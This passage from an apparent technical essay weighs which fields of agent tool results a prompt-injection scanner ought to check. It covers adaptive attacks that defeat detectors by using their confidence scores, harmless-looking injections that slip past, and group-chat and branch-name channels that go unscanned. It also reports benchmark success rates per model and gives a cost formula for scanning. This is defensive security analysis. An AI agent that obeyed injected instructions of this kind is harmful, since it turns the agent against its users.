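Skipping a field lets through only the additional attacks that the scanner would have caught there. If a determined attacker can get past the scanner in the body, they have less reason to move the injection to the branch name, and scanning the branch name is less useful.

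*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Four were detectors: ProtectAI's, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. An automated search repeatedly revised the injected text, using the detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against PIGuard. Competition participants also found 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

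Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful. One that got past ProtectAI's detector read like an office policy on record-keeping, much like the restructuring e-mail. To flag such texts, detectors would also have to flag a lot of ordinary business writing. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are limited but useful, mainly because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

The rates apply to an attacker who can try many versions and see the scores. Someone who sends one e-mail to a company with an unknown scanner has a much harder task. A marker test or a set of old attacks will therefore overestimate recall against a persistent attacker, but may be about right for a casual one.

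More recent pop-up experiments on web agents by Zhang and colleagues gave similar results. Three detectors raised no alarms, even for fixed pop-ups that the attacker hadn't adapted to them. A fourth, SnapGuard, kept the attack success rate to 15.9% against agents that also received a list of page elements, but the rate rose to 80.6% after the attacker adapted. Several of the defences had reduced attack success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups with openly malicious text.

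Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. Attack success fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that saw only screenshots, and to 76.7% for the others. The 0% is probably optimistic, because it seems to come from testing on the existing attack pages rather than on new attacks adapted to the retrained detector.

### Where benchmarks put their injections

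To measure recall by field, a benchmark has to put the same attacks in many fields. Most benchmarks put attacks only in places with plenty of room for prose.

AgentDojo's typical injections are in the content of an e-mail or the subject of a bank payment. InjecAgent uses prewritten tool responses that already contain attacks, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues report their results on it by type of attack, not by field. They also found that InjecAgent's "enhanced" attacks worked less well than the basic ones, probably because they look too malicious. A detector's recall on such a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its recall on less obvious attacks.

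*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt injection evaluation by Gray Swan, a security company, on 85 recorded agent sessions. Each injection had to be in a place that arbitrary attackers could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. The length requirement rules out logins, branch names and file names, so a good result wouldn't show whether the model resists instructions in those fields.

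*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests an OpenClaw agent in a more realistic setup, on a real server with working e-mail, chat and cryptocurrency accounts. In 150 of its 169 cases, the injection is in the text of an e-mail, a local to-do list or a tutorial posted on the web. The e-mails have an ordinary subject line and carry the attack in the body. Another 15 cases use group chats, and four use code repositories with harmful code.

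| Where the attack was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
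| First three rows only | 150 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 20.7% |

The last row is calculated from the first three. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed only one of the 150 written injections, and most of its 10.7% comes from the group chats. OpenClaw passed group messages to the model under the same label as the user's own requests, so a scanner that checks only tool results wouldn't have scanned them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence with GPT-5.3-Codex, and attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%. It has three parts:

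- Before the model reads its input, patterns look for six kinds of suspicious text. One kind is the name of a key, such as a key that refers to a system prompt or to overriding instructions.
- Before a tool runs, fixed rules allow the call, block it or send it to a person for approval.
- After a tool has run, the software checks its output. If the output is long, it samples several regions, including the beginning, middle and end.

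The sampling limits the scan by position, so this step doesn't read the text between samples. In a hypothetical case, a scanner that took three samples of 1,000 characters from an output of 30,000 would read a tenth of the text. However, this step looks mainly for things like passwords, sensitive file paths and network commands, while the first part searches for injection phrases.

We can't tell how much the scanning contributed to the 0%, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test the parts separately. The rules for tool calls could have stopped every attack on their own. Seven of them were written for the resources in the benchmark, such as crypto wallets and firewall settings. In calculating the 0%, Zhao and colleagues also counted a call as stopped if it went to a person for review. On ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls.

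In the pop-up benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the visible text contains the instruction to click, and the harmful URL is only a pointer. Liu's experiment that removed keys comes closest to measuring recall by field, but all its attacks are in values. With the keys removed and false alarms held to 1%, Liu found that ProtectAI's second classifier caught only 13.2% of the AgentDojo injections.

None of these benchmarks compares how often a scanner catches the same instruction in an identifier, a URL, a key and a body. Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) used 20 scenarios and changed which tool call returned the injection. A similar study could keep the tool call fixed and change the field, rewriting each attack to fit the field's length and allowed characters. A team can do this on a small scale with its own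 tools. If a scanner catches none of 100 varied attacks in a field, its recall there on attacks of that kind is probably below 3%.

### Deciding whether to scan a field

Scanning a field is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the extra false alarms and computing time. For one tool result, this means

a × s × r × L > f × C + t

where

- a is the chance that the field contains an attack
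- s is the chance that the model would obey it
- r is the scanner's recall in that field
- L is the loss from a successful attack
- f is the added chance of a false alarm
- C is the cost of a false alarm
- t is the cost of the computing time.

For the branch name in our pull request, we assume that one result in 20,000 contains an attack there, the model follows 10% of these attacks, the scanner catches half, and a successful attack costs $50,000. Scanning then prevents an expected loss of 12.5 cents per result. If it adds false alarms in 0.2% of results at $5 each, plus a hundredth of a cent per result for computing, scanning costs about 1 cent per result. The team should therefore scan the branch name unless attacks are rarer than about one in 250,000 results.

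Whether scanning is worthwhile depends heavily on the scanner. If the classifier handles identifiers badly and adds false alarms in 5% of results, scanning costs 25 cents and isn't worth it, though narrow patterns or a word limit might still be. If attackers adapt and recall falls from 50% to 5%, scanning prevents only 1.25 cents of loss, which barely covers the original cost.

The hardest value to estimate is a, because it depends on the decision to scan or skip the field. A team that has never found an attack in a branch name might set a close to zero and skip the field, which would give attackers who notice a reason to use it. It is safer to estimate a as if attackers already knew which fields the scanner skips.

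The team should also count only the detections and false alarms that scanning this field adds. If another field in the same result would have triggered the alarm anyway, scanning the branch name adds neither. If the scanner is in report-only mode, r is effectively zero unless someone reads the reports in time to stop the agent.
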